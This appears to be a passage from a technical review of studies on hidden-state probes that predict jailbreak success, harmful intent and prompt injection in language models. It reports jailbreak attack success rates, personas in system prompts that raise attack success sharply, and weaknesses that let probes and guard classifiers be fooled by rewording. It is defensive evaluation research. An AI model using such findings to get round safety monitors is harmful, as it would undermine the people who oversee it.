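Ashok and May also tested their probes on datasets left out of training, but only for multiple-choice questions and for judging whether a text is positive or negative. For each dataset, they trained and calibrated a probe on all the others of the same type. When the probe's confidence was high enough, its prediction replaced the model's written reasoning and answer. This reduced computation by 81% on average and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. On datasets included in training, which covered five types of task, computation fell by 65% on average and accuracy rose by about half a point.

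These figures understate how often the probe mispredicted the model, because they measure whether the final answer was correct. Ashok and May found that the model was more likely to be wrong on questions where the probe mispredicted it. Their multiple-choice questions had only two options, so when the probe mispredicted a model that would have chosen the wrong one, the system gave the correct answer. None of these tests involved refusals, so they don't show whether a refusal probe would work on a new collection of harmful requests.

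Some behaviours were hard to predict even on familiar data. The probes did little better than chance at predicting whether the model's multiple-choice answer would be wrong. Ashok and May suggest that a probe can use only what the hidden state already encodes, and that a model which lacks a fact may have no internal sign that its answer is wrong. This limit doesn't seem to be general. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues predicted whether models would succeed at maths and coding tasks substantially better from hidden states than from question length or weighted word counts.

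When the probes had to predict how confident the model would be in its own response, they were confident on only about 4% of prompts. They also did slightly worse when the model's responses were longer (a correlation of about −0.06). Probes worked better on tokens late in the prompt. On one set of reading-comprehension questions, probes on the first quarter of the question's tokens were close to random, and accuracy jumped at the final tokens. Fewer than 1,000 labelled examples were often enough to train a good probe. In a comparison of Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, the probes were more accurate on larger models.

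### Telling successful jailbreaks from failed ones

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, used only harmful requests, so detecting harmful intent could not help predict the outcome. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 requests, which gives 10,500 attempts. Their reported total of 10,800 probably also includes the 300 requests sent without an attack. An automated grader marked an attempt as successful if the response fulfilled the request, even with a caveat.

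Most of the jailbreak attempts in Kirch and colleagues' study failed. Across attack methods, the median success rate for the five target models ranged from 2% for Llama 3.2 3B to 26% for Ministral 8B. The researchers balanced the data so that half the examples were successes, which means random guessing would be 50% accurate. They then randomly assigned 80% of the examples to training and 20% to testing, so every attack method appeared in both sets.

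They compared logistic regression, a neural network with one hidden layer of eight units, and a small transformer as probes on the last prompt token. When the hidden state was averaged over all layers, the probes were more than 80% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% accurate for Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The neural network and the transformer were at most slightly better than logistic regression.

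A classifier can do well on this test by identifying the attack method and learning how often it works. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best method succeeded 40% of the time and the median method 4%. If a dataset contained just two such methods, each applied to 300 requests, they would produce 120 and 12 successes. A balanced sample would combine these 132 successes with 132 of the failures, about 51 from the stronger method and 81 from the weaker one. A classifier that always predicted success for the stronger method and failure for the weaker one would classify about 201 of the 264 prompts correctly, or 76%.

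This classifier doesn't use the request, and its only information about the target model is the two success rates, which come from the labels. A classifier using word counts or an external embedding could identify the method just as easily, so an accuracy of 80% doesn't by itself indicate an own-model advantage. A baseline given only the method that produced each prompt would show how much the hidden states add. The random split has a similar problem with the requests, because each one appears with up to 35 methods and its versions can fall on both sides of the split.

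The labels and the choice of token also limit such probes. A label taken from one response is noisy, so Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes on scores computed from groups of similar responses by Llama 3.2 3B. *Before the Last Token* (2026) found that probes trained on the last token to separate harmful from benign prompts missed many jailbreaks, although earlier tokens contained evidence of harm.

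### Attack methods left out of training

Kirch and colleagues next tested whether the probes worked on unfamiliar attacks. They trained the probes on all but one of the most successful attack methods and tested them on the one left out. The table gives the average accuracy on the omitted methods, with the attacks' success rates for comparison.

| Target model | Median success rate | Highest success rate | Linear probe | Small network | Small transformer |
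|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 4% | 35% | 47% | 52% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 40% | 62% | 55% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 14% | 64% | 55% | 62% |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | over 90% | 79% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | over 60% | 41% | 51% | 48% |

Three of the fifteen averages are below 50%, and only the three for Ministral exceed 70%. Accuracy also differed widely between methods, which the averages don't show. For Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe was more than 80% accurate in 36% of the tests. Its overall average was 62%, so it averaged at most about 52% in the rest.

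If a single internal signal rose whenever any jailbreak was about to work, a probe trained on several methods should be able to detect it with a new one. Kirch and colleagues conclude from the poor transfer that different attacks succeed through different features of the prompt. Their result is good evidence against a shared signal that ordinary training would easily find, but weaker evidence against any shared signal at all. A probe could do well on the training data by learning to recognise familiar methods, which doesn't help with a new one, and so fail to learn a shared signal that was harder to extract. Kirch and colleagues accept that their probes may have missed universal features.

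The accuracies below 50% also don't necessarily mean that the probes rank successes below failures. Nearly all of these tests contained 300 prompts, the number of attempts per method, so they seem to include every attempt rather than a balanced sample. If so, 50% is the wrong benchmark. No attack on Llama 3.2 3B succeeded more than 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would be at least 86% accurate on any omitted method, far above the best probe's 64%. A probe could instead score below 50% because it predicts success too often for a method that rarely works. AUROC would distinguish this from a reversed ranking. Either problem would make the probe inaccurate if it were deployed with its original threshold, but only a reversed ranking would show that it had learned something misleading about success.

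Ministral, which Kirch and colleagues describe as a model without safety fine-tuning, is the exception to the poor transfer. Perhaps attacks differ mainly in how they get around safety training, and so have more in common when a model has little of it, but one model is not enough to establish this.

### Repeated requests can inflate a score

Multiple versions of a single request are a bigger problem in a smaller dataset. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, studied how jailbreaks depend on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. They kept each wrapped request fixed and changed only the persona in the system prompt. Five personas described personality traits, such as openness or agreeableness, and a sixth condition had no persona. None of the personas was meant to affect safety, but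 one raised the success rate of an attack on Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%.

If a researcher uses an external encoder to embed only the user's message, the vector is the same in all six conditions, so a classifier that uses it can't predict any of the changes. The target model's hidden state reflects both the persona and the request. A fair comparison therefore has to give the external encoder the system prompt as well.

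Park and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe to predict whether jailbreaks would succeed against Llama 2 13B, using the hidden state of the last prompt token. They had 300 examples, from 50 harmful requests under six conditions. The AUROC was between 0.971 and 0.976 at the three layers they tested. Taken at face value, this would be among the best evidence that a model's hidden states predict whether a jailbreak will work.

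The score is hard to interpret because versions of the same request may have been in both the training and test data. Park and colleagues describe their cross-validation only as five-fold and stratified. Stratification gives each fold about the same share of successes, but it doesn't keep the six versions of a request together. If they assigned versions to folds without regard to the request, on average about four of the five other versions of each test prompt were in the training data. The probe could then identify the request and predict the same outcome as for its other versions.

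The published success rates allow an estimate of how much this could help. They were 14% with no persona and 38%, 22%, 18%, 14% and 6% with the five personas, which makes 56 successes among the 300 examples. Suppose the requests differ consistently in difficulty, so that a request that succeeds under one persona also succeeds under every persona with a higher success rate. Scoring each prompt by the share of the same request's five other versions that succeeded then gives an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.67 for scoring it by its persona's success rate alone. A classifier that learned both the difficulty of each request and the effect of each persona could get close to 1 without learning anything that applies to a new request.

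The real outcomes were probably less regular, so this doesn't prove that the probe worked that way. But the text shows which request and persona were used, and an external embedding would contain that information too. The results by layer also fit this explanation. A probe that only has to recognise a familiar request may not need the deeper layers, and the AUROC was already 0.971 at layer 4. Ashok and May, by contrast, found early layers poor at predicting behaviour in their own tasks.

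Park and colleagues also applied the probe to 15 role prompts from a public collection, such as tutor and engineer, and the AUROC fell to 0.890. The test changed the system prompts but apparently kept the same 50 requests, so memorizing which requests tend to succeed would still help the probe. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned features specific to one family of system prompts, since a probe trained and tested on the role prompts reached 0.943.

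They also report a correlation of 0.94 between a condition's success rate and the average position of its prompts along the probe's direction. This adds little evidence beyond the AUROC, because a probe that predicts success accurately tends to give higher scores to conditions with more successes.

Keeping all versions of a request in the same fold would remove the problem, because the probe would train on 40 requests and predict outcomes for ten it had never seen. The margin of error would be larger than with 300 independent examples, because the examples come from only 50 requests. At least 19 of these requests succeeded under some condition, since the most effective persona alone produced 19 successes. If few others succeeded, each fold would contain only about four requests that ever did.

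## How much of a probe's accuracy comes from surface wording

A probe can use wording as a shortcut, which inflates its score even when no request appears twice in the data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues tested how far probes rely on wording. Their probes predict harmful intent, so the results don't directly show how a target model responds to a request.

### The fall on new data

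Wang and colleagues trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine that took the last prompt token's hidden state at the last layer as input. The prompts came from seven harmful collections, such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and four harmless ones, such as Alpaca and Dolly, with at most 500 prompts from each. When the training and test prompts came from the same pair of collections, accuracy was consistently above 98%.

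For the test on new data, each probe was trained on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes correctly classified 79 to 95% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, but only 0 to 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4 to 43% of those in AdvBench.

Dolly contains only harmless prompts and HarmBench only harmful ones, so a probe that never flagged anything would score 100% on Dolly and 0% on HarmBench. A threshold set too high for the new prompts could therefore lower HarmBench scores even if the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. But the threshold can't fully explain the low scores, because nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. One Gemma probe flagged about 10% of Dolly and none of HarmBench.

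Sentence form may be part of the reason. Alpaca is mostly commands, while BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions are mostly questions. A probe that learned to flag questions would miss most of HarmBench and AdvBench, which are largely commands, and would flag some harmless questions in Dolly.

### Word counts do almost as well

As a text baseline, Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word:

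$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid x)}{P(\text{benign} \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{benign})} + \sum_v n_v(x)\,\log\frac{P(v \mid \text{harmful})}{P(v \mid \text{benign})}.$$

Here *n<sub>v</sub>(x)* is the number of times word *v* occurs in prompt *x*. Suppose "bomb" makes up one in 1,000 words of the harmful training prompts and one in 100,000 words of the benign ones. Each occurrence of "bomb" in a prompt then multiplies the odds that the prompt is harmful by 100. The method can also count sequences of two or three words, but it ignores all other word order.

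On familiar data, naive Bayes was 84 to 100% accurate, and above 95% for most pairs of collections, so 98% accuracy on such data is not evidence that a probe uses anything beyond vocabulary. It also doesn't prove that the probe uses vocabulary, since two classifiers can make the same predictions for different reasons. A small difference in accuracy can also mean a large difference in the number of errors, since a classifier that is 95% accurate makes five times as many as one that is 99% accurate.

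### Harmless requests in harmful phrasing

To find out which features the probes used, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o "clean" the harmful prompts. It replaced the harmful terms with harmless ones and kept the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for a cleaned prompt is benign. They then had GPT-4o reword the cleaned prompts, changing the sentence structure but not the meaning. The table gives the accuracy of probes whose benign training data was Alpaca.

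| Target model | Harmful collection | Original data | Cleaned prompts | Cleaned and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

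After Wang and colleagues removed the harmful terms from prompts, the probes still flagged 63 to 92% of the resulting harmless requests across the collections. The probes therefore did not depend mainly on those terms. Rewording the harmless prompts without changing what they asked for then corrected most of these errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", meaning the typical phrasing of the harmful prompts.

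The cleaned prompts may exaggerate this effect, because the probes had probably trained on the originals of many of them. MaliciousInstruct, another of the harmful collections, has 100 prompts, so testing only the held-out fifth would produce scores in multiples of 5%. Because the reported scores include 11%, 17% and 22%, the test seems to have used cleaned versions of the whole collection. A probe could flag a prompt because it closely resembles one particular training prompt, and rewording would remove that resemblance too.

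The experiment also does not show how the probes classify harmful prompts reworded in the same way. Probes that still flagged these prompts would have to be using something besides phrasing.

In a further test of trigger words, the probes flagged 40 to 80% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which contain alarming words but have no harmful intent. The cleaned prompts, which had suspicious phrasing but no harmful terms, also caused false alarms, so either cue seems to be enough. The test does not fully separate the two cues, however, because many XSTest prompts are also "How can I ..." questions, which are common in harmful collections.

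The choice of classifier doesn't explain these failures. Logistic regression and a small neural network both reached 99% accuracy on familiar data from Gemma 3 4B but classified only 23 to 30% of cleaned prompts correctly. Safety training also made little difference. Probes caught 33 to 47% of AdvBench prompts on base models and 34 to 43% on the corresponding chat models. A probe's accuracy is poor evidence about refusal if the probe works about equally well on a model that hasn't been trained to refuse.

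Even layer depth mattered little on familiar data. Probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the prompt, were 94 to 98% accurate.

### Why an untrained network can pass the test

Maruyama and Pace (2026), in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, tested 39 checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo 3 7B, from its random weights before training to the finished chat model. For each of seven categories of harm, such as violence or financial crime, they took up to 1,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails collection and an equal number of harmless ones from Alpaca. They averaged each group's hidden states at layer 15 and used the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one as a probe.

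In an earlier version of the study, Maruyama and Pace reported that the probe's AUROC was about 0.9 or more in every category, even at the earliest checkpoints. A model with random weights has no concept of harm, so the score must come from the prompts.

The structure of a transformer explains how this is possible. Before training, each token in the vocabulary already has its own random vector, which is the same every time the token occurs. Attention in an untrained model spreads its weight almost evenly over the tokens it can access. The last token's hidden state is therefore roughly

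$$h \approx e_{x_T} + A \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_{x_t},$$

where *T* is the number of tokens, *e* is the random vector of a token, and *A* is a fixed random matrix. This simplified formula leaves out the model's other random operations, which distort the average but don't erase it. If *n<sub>v</sub>* is the number of times token *v* occurs, the average contributes

$$w \cdot A \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_{x_t} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_v n_v\,(w \cdot A e_v)$$

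to the score of a probe with weights *w*. Each token adds a fixed amount every time it occurs, just as in naive Bayes.

The random vectors also interfere little with one another. Hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, and the dot product of two random vectors of length one in that space is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If a probe takes the dot product of the vector for "bomb" with the sum of 20 token vectors, one occurrence of the word contributes 1, while the other 19 tokens together contribute about √19 × 0.016, or 0.07. The probe can therefore easily detect the word, even though the network has learned nothing about its meaning.

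An untrained network cannot relate "bomb" to "explosive", so a probe on its hidden states should be less accurate when the vocabulary changes. To test this, Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different words but the same meaning. The probe's AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories, but stayed high for the finished model. For violence and privacy, it stayed near its maximum even with random weights, so the rewriting must have left other cues in place. Length and punctuation are plausible cues, because only the instructions for rewriting harmful prompts specified the same average length and punctuation as in the training data.

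Two further checks suggest that the high starting score comes from the data, not the method. With randomly assigned labels, the average AUROC over 20 runs was 0.51. A direction for true and false statements, built from a different dataset, did not start with a score near the maximum and improved during training.

Maruyama and Pace also reused the cleaned prompts from *False Sense of Security*, testing how well a probe ranked harmful prompts above their cleaned versions, which have nearly the same structure. The AUROC was close to chance for the untrained model and generally rose during training. The trained model's hidden states therefore help to separate a harmful prompt from its harmless counterpart. The fixed-threshold accuracies of Wang and colleagues could not show this, because a probe can flag both prompts and still give the harmful one a higher score.

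When only the harmless prompts were reworded, the untrained model's AUROC was high again. Rewording only those prompts creates a new difference in style, which a probe can detect even in random hidden states. Some of the recovery in accuracy that Wang and colleagues saw after rewording may also come from GPT-4o's style.

### What this means for sentence embeddings

A good sentence embedding reflects a prompt's vocabulary and topic and, unlike random token vectors, places synonyms close together. If word counts nearly match a probe, such an embedding should too. This is an inference, because *False Sense of Security* used word counts as its baseline, not embeddings. Whether it holds also depends on the encoder. In the jailbreak experiments of Hawkins and colleagues, vectors from an unmodified BERT did worse than word counts.

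Even a probe on a network with random weights can score well on an easy set of harmful and benign prompts, so high accuracy on such a set is very weak evidence about the target model. Any advantage of the target model's hidden states over external embeddings can only show up on prompts whose labels can't be predicted from surface wording.

The misleading queries in *Structured but Silent* meet this condition, though their labels are the capabilities a query calls for, not harm. The share of these queries with every label correct was 20 to 24 percentage points higher for probes on four models than for the best word-based or sentence-embedding baseline.

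Tsatsos compared probes for harmful intent with text baselines on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. Each test used a type of prompt that neither classifier had trained on. The best text baseline, which used sequences of three to five characters, had an AUROC of 0.73, and the probes on the four base models scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher. When Tsatsos applied the same classifiers to OR-Bench, the text baseline fell to 0.64, and the probes fell to between 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 for the largest Qwen model.

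These probes clearly used more than vocabulary, but the extra information may not be specific to the target model. A strong external encoder might also distinguish killing a person from killing a Python process. The probes were trained on base models, so their extra accuracy also can't come from refusal training.

The result may differ when the label depends on the model's own behaviour. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested the argument of *False Sense of Security* on safety classifiers, using probes to find the unsafe items that each classifier had missed. The probes caught 29 to 81% of these items, while a baseline using word counts caught 7 to 56% and was worse by at least 21.6 percentage points in all six comparisons. The researchers did not tune the baseline's penalty on large weights, so the true margin may be smaller. Still, word counts were much weaker at predicting a particular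 model's mistakes than they usually are at detecting harm.

### Whether the model has a concept of harm

Even when a probe relies on shortcuts, the target model may have better information about harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the answers were 96.5 to 100% correct on the same collections where the probes had failed. They conclude that the models can recognise harm but the probes don't use this ability.

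Asking models directly whether a prompt is harmful is an imperfect test, because they could also answer by relying on alarming words. They were asked only about ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, not cleaned ones. The question also changes the hidden states, so a model might work out whether a prompt is harmful only when asked. Recognising harm doesn't guarantee a refusal either, since the signals for harm and refusal in the hidden states seem to be partly separate.

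There is also a simple reason why a probe might ignore good information. Suppose each hidden state contains two features, a shortcut of size *s* and a true signal of harm of size *r*. Both are positive for every harmful training prompt and negative for every benign one. A linear support vector machine then chooses the smallest weights that separate the classes by a fixed margin, which gives

$$w = \frac{(s, r)}{s^2 + r^2}.$$

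If the shortcut is three times as large as the signal of harm, it contributes 0.9 of an ordinary harmful prompt's score of 1, and the signal of harm contributes 0.1. A cleaned prompt keeps the shortcut but reverses the signal of harm, so it scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the probe flags it as harmful. The probe makes this error even though the hidden state contains a perfect signal of harm and the probe ranks every harmful prompt above every cleaned one. Training didn't put more weight on that signal because the shortcut matched the label in every training example.

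If this is right, better training data should improve the probe. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) fitted probes to easy data from AdvBench and Alpaca, then tested them on pairs of harmful and harmless requests with the same topic and similar phrasing. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that the AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.59 and 0.69.

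Balani and Panda instead trained probes on XSTest itself. On the English prompts, their probe for Qwen2.5 7B reached 0.997, compared with 1.000 when trained and tested on AdvBench and Alpaca. The best layer was later for XSTest, moving from 13 to 23 out of 28 in Qwen and from 3 to 20 out of 32 in a second model, Aya Expanse 8B. This would make sense if the harder distinction needs more processing.

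The score of 0.997 probably overstates how well such a probe handles new kinds of prompts. Balani and Panda used ordinary cross-validation, so prompts of the same type could appear in both training and test data. Tsatsos put each type in only one of the two and got 0.88 to 0.93, though with different models. Testing on translated prompts also revealed a weakness that did not appear with the easy data. On Amharic versions of the prompts, the Qwen probe trained on easy English data scored 0.977, while the one trained on XSTest scored only 0.561.

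A similar change to the training data helped with prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) added a clean twin for certain attacks, an identical text without the injected instruction. The same classifier then raised false alarms on 17% of clean twins, down from 59%, and its AUROC rose from 0.92 to 0.98. On applications left out of training, false alarms on twins fell from 39% to 6%.

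Researchers can also change the prompt instead of the training data. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign, and trained the probe on the last token of that instruction. On datasets left out of training, average AUROC was higher than with a probe on the unmodified prompt, by 3.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.2 for Gemma 4 12B, but only 0.6 for Qwen3.5 9B, where the probe on the unmodified prompt already scored close to the maximum.

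This fits the idea that the model has useful information that an ordinary probe misses, but it doesn't prove that the model has a concept of harm. Asking for the meaningless labels A and B worked almost as well, with gains of 3.6 points for Llama and 2.7 for Gemma. David and Fomin therefore don't claim that their probe detects harm itself.

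## Testing on datasets the classifier has never seen

A probe that relies on phrasing typical of its training datasets should do worse on a dataset it has never seen. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin measured this drop using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Of these prompts, 47% are malicious, including direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The labels record whether a prompt is malicious. Other tests of probes on held-out datasets, and comparisons of probes with separate safety classifiers, also use labels for harmful content, so none of these studies shows how well a classifier predicts whether a target model will refuse.

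### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin's main probe is logistic regression on the last-layer hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B, at the token that ends the user's message. Ordinary cross-validation splits the prompts at random, so the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. Leave-one-dataset-out testing has four steps:

1. Set aside every prompt from one dataset.
2. Train a new probe on all the other datasets.
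3. Use it to score the prompts that were set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has had a turn, then combine the scores.

Fomin merged two datasets that attack the same password-protected assistant, which leaves 17 rounds of testing. The scores from these rounds have to be combined because 11 of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, and AUROC can't be computed without both classes.

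When the probe was tested on datasets left out of its training, its AUROC dropped from 0.996 to 0.912, so the share of malicious–benign pairs it ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.920 for Gemma 3 27B, from 0.998 to 0.845 for Qwen3.5 4B and from 0.998 to 0.829 for Qwen3.5 2B. Fomin reports that these drops range from 8.0 to 16.5 points, but the rounded scores for Qwen3.5 2B differ by 16.9.

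The combined AUROC compares scores from 17 different probes. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, a benign prompt scored by the first can outrank a malicious prompt scored by the second, even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. These differences between probes can't explain the whole drop, because a single probe scores every prompt in each of the six datasets that contain both classes, and the AUROC on those datasets still ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

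Six datasets have official test splits, which allow a direct comparison of accuracy with and without each dataset in the training data. The two columns use different samples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Malicious prompts | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
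| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

A probe that does well on one new dataset may do badly on the next. The Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. It also caught 99% of InjecAgent, where attackers plant instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls, while the probe for Qwen3.5 2B caught none of it. Part of the problem is that the best threshold for the Llama probe ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset, so a developer facing a new source of prompts wouldn't know which to use.

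Even this test may be too easy. When Fomin left out AdvBench, the similar HarmBench was still in the training data. Leaving out both at once reduced accuracy on direct harmful requests from 71.1% to 44.6%. About a tenth of the prompts, all benign, also have an exact copy in another dataset, and that copy stays in the training data when only the prompt's own dataset is left out.

### Recognising where a prompt came from

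If every prompt in a dataset has the same label, a classifier can predict the label by recognising the dataset. For example, Enron contains only benign emails, so the classifier can learn to label prompts formatted like corporate emails as benign.

A classifier could score each prompt by identifying which dataset it came from and using the share of that dataset's prompts that are malicious. Given the sizes and labels of Fomin's datasets, this shortcut alone would classify about 90% of the prompts correctly in cross-validation, with an AUROC of 0.97. It would provide no basis for a prediction on a dataset left out of training.

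Hidden states contain enough information to identify the source dataset. Fomin trained a logistic regression to do this using the same last-layer states as the main probe, and it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when the regression used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers (the features), most of them zero. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a single concept.

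External embeddings seem to carry the same information. Using text embeddings, Fomin measured an average similarity between prompts of 0.635 within a dataset and 0.545 between datasets, compared with 0.751 and 0.662 for hidden states. The difference is about 0.09 in both cases, although similarities in two different spaces aren't strictly comparable. A classifier built on sentence embeddings could therefore use the same shortcut. Fomin didn't test one, so the experiment doesn't show whether its performance would drop more or less than the probe's on a new dataset.

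The gap remains on datasets with both classes, so single-class datasets don't fully explain it. Fomin excluded BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, and found that accuracy on the other five mixed datasets was 12.5 points lower on average when the tested dataset was left out of training. A prompt's source reveals much less about its label in these datasets than in single-class ones. But a mixed dataset can have its own regularities, for instance if its creators wrote the attacks themselves and copied the benign prompts from elsewhere. The creators may also have their own definition of an attack, which a probe can't learn from other datasets.

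The gap can reflect unfamiliar attacks as well as shortcuts. Mosscap is the only source of password-extraction attempts, so leaving it out of training removes every example of that attack. A probe might then do badly on Mosscap simply because its training data contained nothing similar.

### Features that depend on one dataset

To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin trained a probe on the sparse autoencoder's features and checked how much each feature's weight depended on any one dataset. If *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of feature *j* in a probe trained on all the data, and *w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup>* is its weight when dataset *i* is left out, the retention of the feature is

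$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A retention near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. A retention near 0 means removing one of the datasets makes the feature almost irrelevant, and a negative retention means the feature starts to count towards the opposite label. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts for Llama 3.1 8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) were shortcuts for Gemma 3 27B.

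These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Low retention also doesn't prove that a feature is misleading. A feature that detects instructions hidden in tool results could be a reliable sign of an attack and still lose its weight when the main dataset with such attacks is removed. When Fomin deleted the 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe, the average AUROC on mixed datasets changed by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the gap.

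Seven standard remedies also failed to close it. The table gives the change in accuracy on datasets left out of training.

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
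| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Give malicious and benign prompts equal weight | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Delete the shortcut features (Gemma 3 27B) | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions did the most harm overall, but the effect varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one collection of email attacks and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The harm probably arose because information about the source overlaps with information about malice. When every example in a dataset has the same label, anything that reveals the label also narrows down the source, so erasing all traces of the source also erases some evidence of malice.

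Leaving out a dataset can't expose a shortcut that all the datasets share. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* demonstrates this with simulated agents in four applications, such as banking and travel booking. A baseline with no access to the words or the model used only seven numbers, four for position in the conversation and three for text lengths. It detected injections in applications left out of training with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96. The simulator plants injections at predictable moments in every application, so the shortcut still works in a new one. When each attack was compared with the same moment without the injection, the baseline's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75.

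### A second test with held-out benchmarks

In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) ran a similar test on nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on six safety benchmarks and tested them on a seventh. They also kept paired variants of a prompt together and chose each probe's layer without using the test benchmark.

The best single-layer probe had an average AUROC of 0.941 when all seven benchmarks contributed to training, and 0.842 on benchmarks left out of training. Unfamiliar prompts may not explain the whole drop, because the first figure comes from one combined test set and the second is an average over separate benchmarks. Scores on the left-out benchmarks ranged from 0.751 for ToxicChat to 0.975 for XSTest.

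Sim and Park's own method, Geometry-Lite, combines information from every layer. At each layer it computes three scores: one from an ordinary linear probe, one from the most similar training prompts, and one from the average hidden states of safe and unsafe prompts. The last of these is

$$m(h) = \lVert h - \mu_{\text{unsafe}} \rVert - \lVert h - \mu_{\text{safe}} \rVert,$$

where *h* is the hidden state and each *μ* is the average for a class. The score is positive when the prompt lies closer to the safe average. The method then summarises how the scores develop through the layers in 39 numbers, such as the share of layers in which the prompt looks unsafe, and gives these to a logistic regression. Its AUROC was 0.955 with all benchmarks in training and 0.898 on omitted ones.

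A simpler method did nearly as well on new benchmarks. It scores each layer only by the prompt's position along the line between the two class averages, then combines the scores. Its AUROC was 0.911 on familiar benchmarks, the lowest of the multi-layer methods, and 0.889 on benchmarks left out of training.

Sim and Park also measured how far apart each kind of score placed safe and unsafe prompts, relative to the spread within each class. On the three hardest benchmarks, the linear probes kept 31% of the separation they had achieved in training, while the class averages kept about 95%. A linear probe is trained to find the combination of numbers that best separates the training prompts, which can include details that appear only in those prompts. Taking the difference between two averages involves no such search, but the result can still reflect surface wording. Maruyama and Pace's directions,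 which also came from class averages, scored well even on an untrained network.

Averages over many prompts can also make these methods look more useful than they would be as filters. On the three hardest benchmarks, Geometry-Lite caught only 29% of unsafe prompts when it flagged 5% of safe ones. Using only its class-average scores raised this to 37.5%, the best result among the combinations tested. The comparison included only methods that use hidden states, so it doesn't show whether performance would have dropped more for a classifier built on external embeddings.

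### Probes against released guard models

Developers often check prompts with a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. It reads the text but has no access to the target's hidden states. Fomin compared the Llama probe with two guard models from Meta: Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters and detects harmful content, and PromptGuard 2, a much smaller encoder trained to detect attacks. Fomin also compared the probe with Llama 3.1 8B itself, asked directly whether a prompt was safe.

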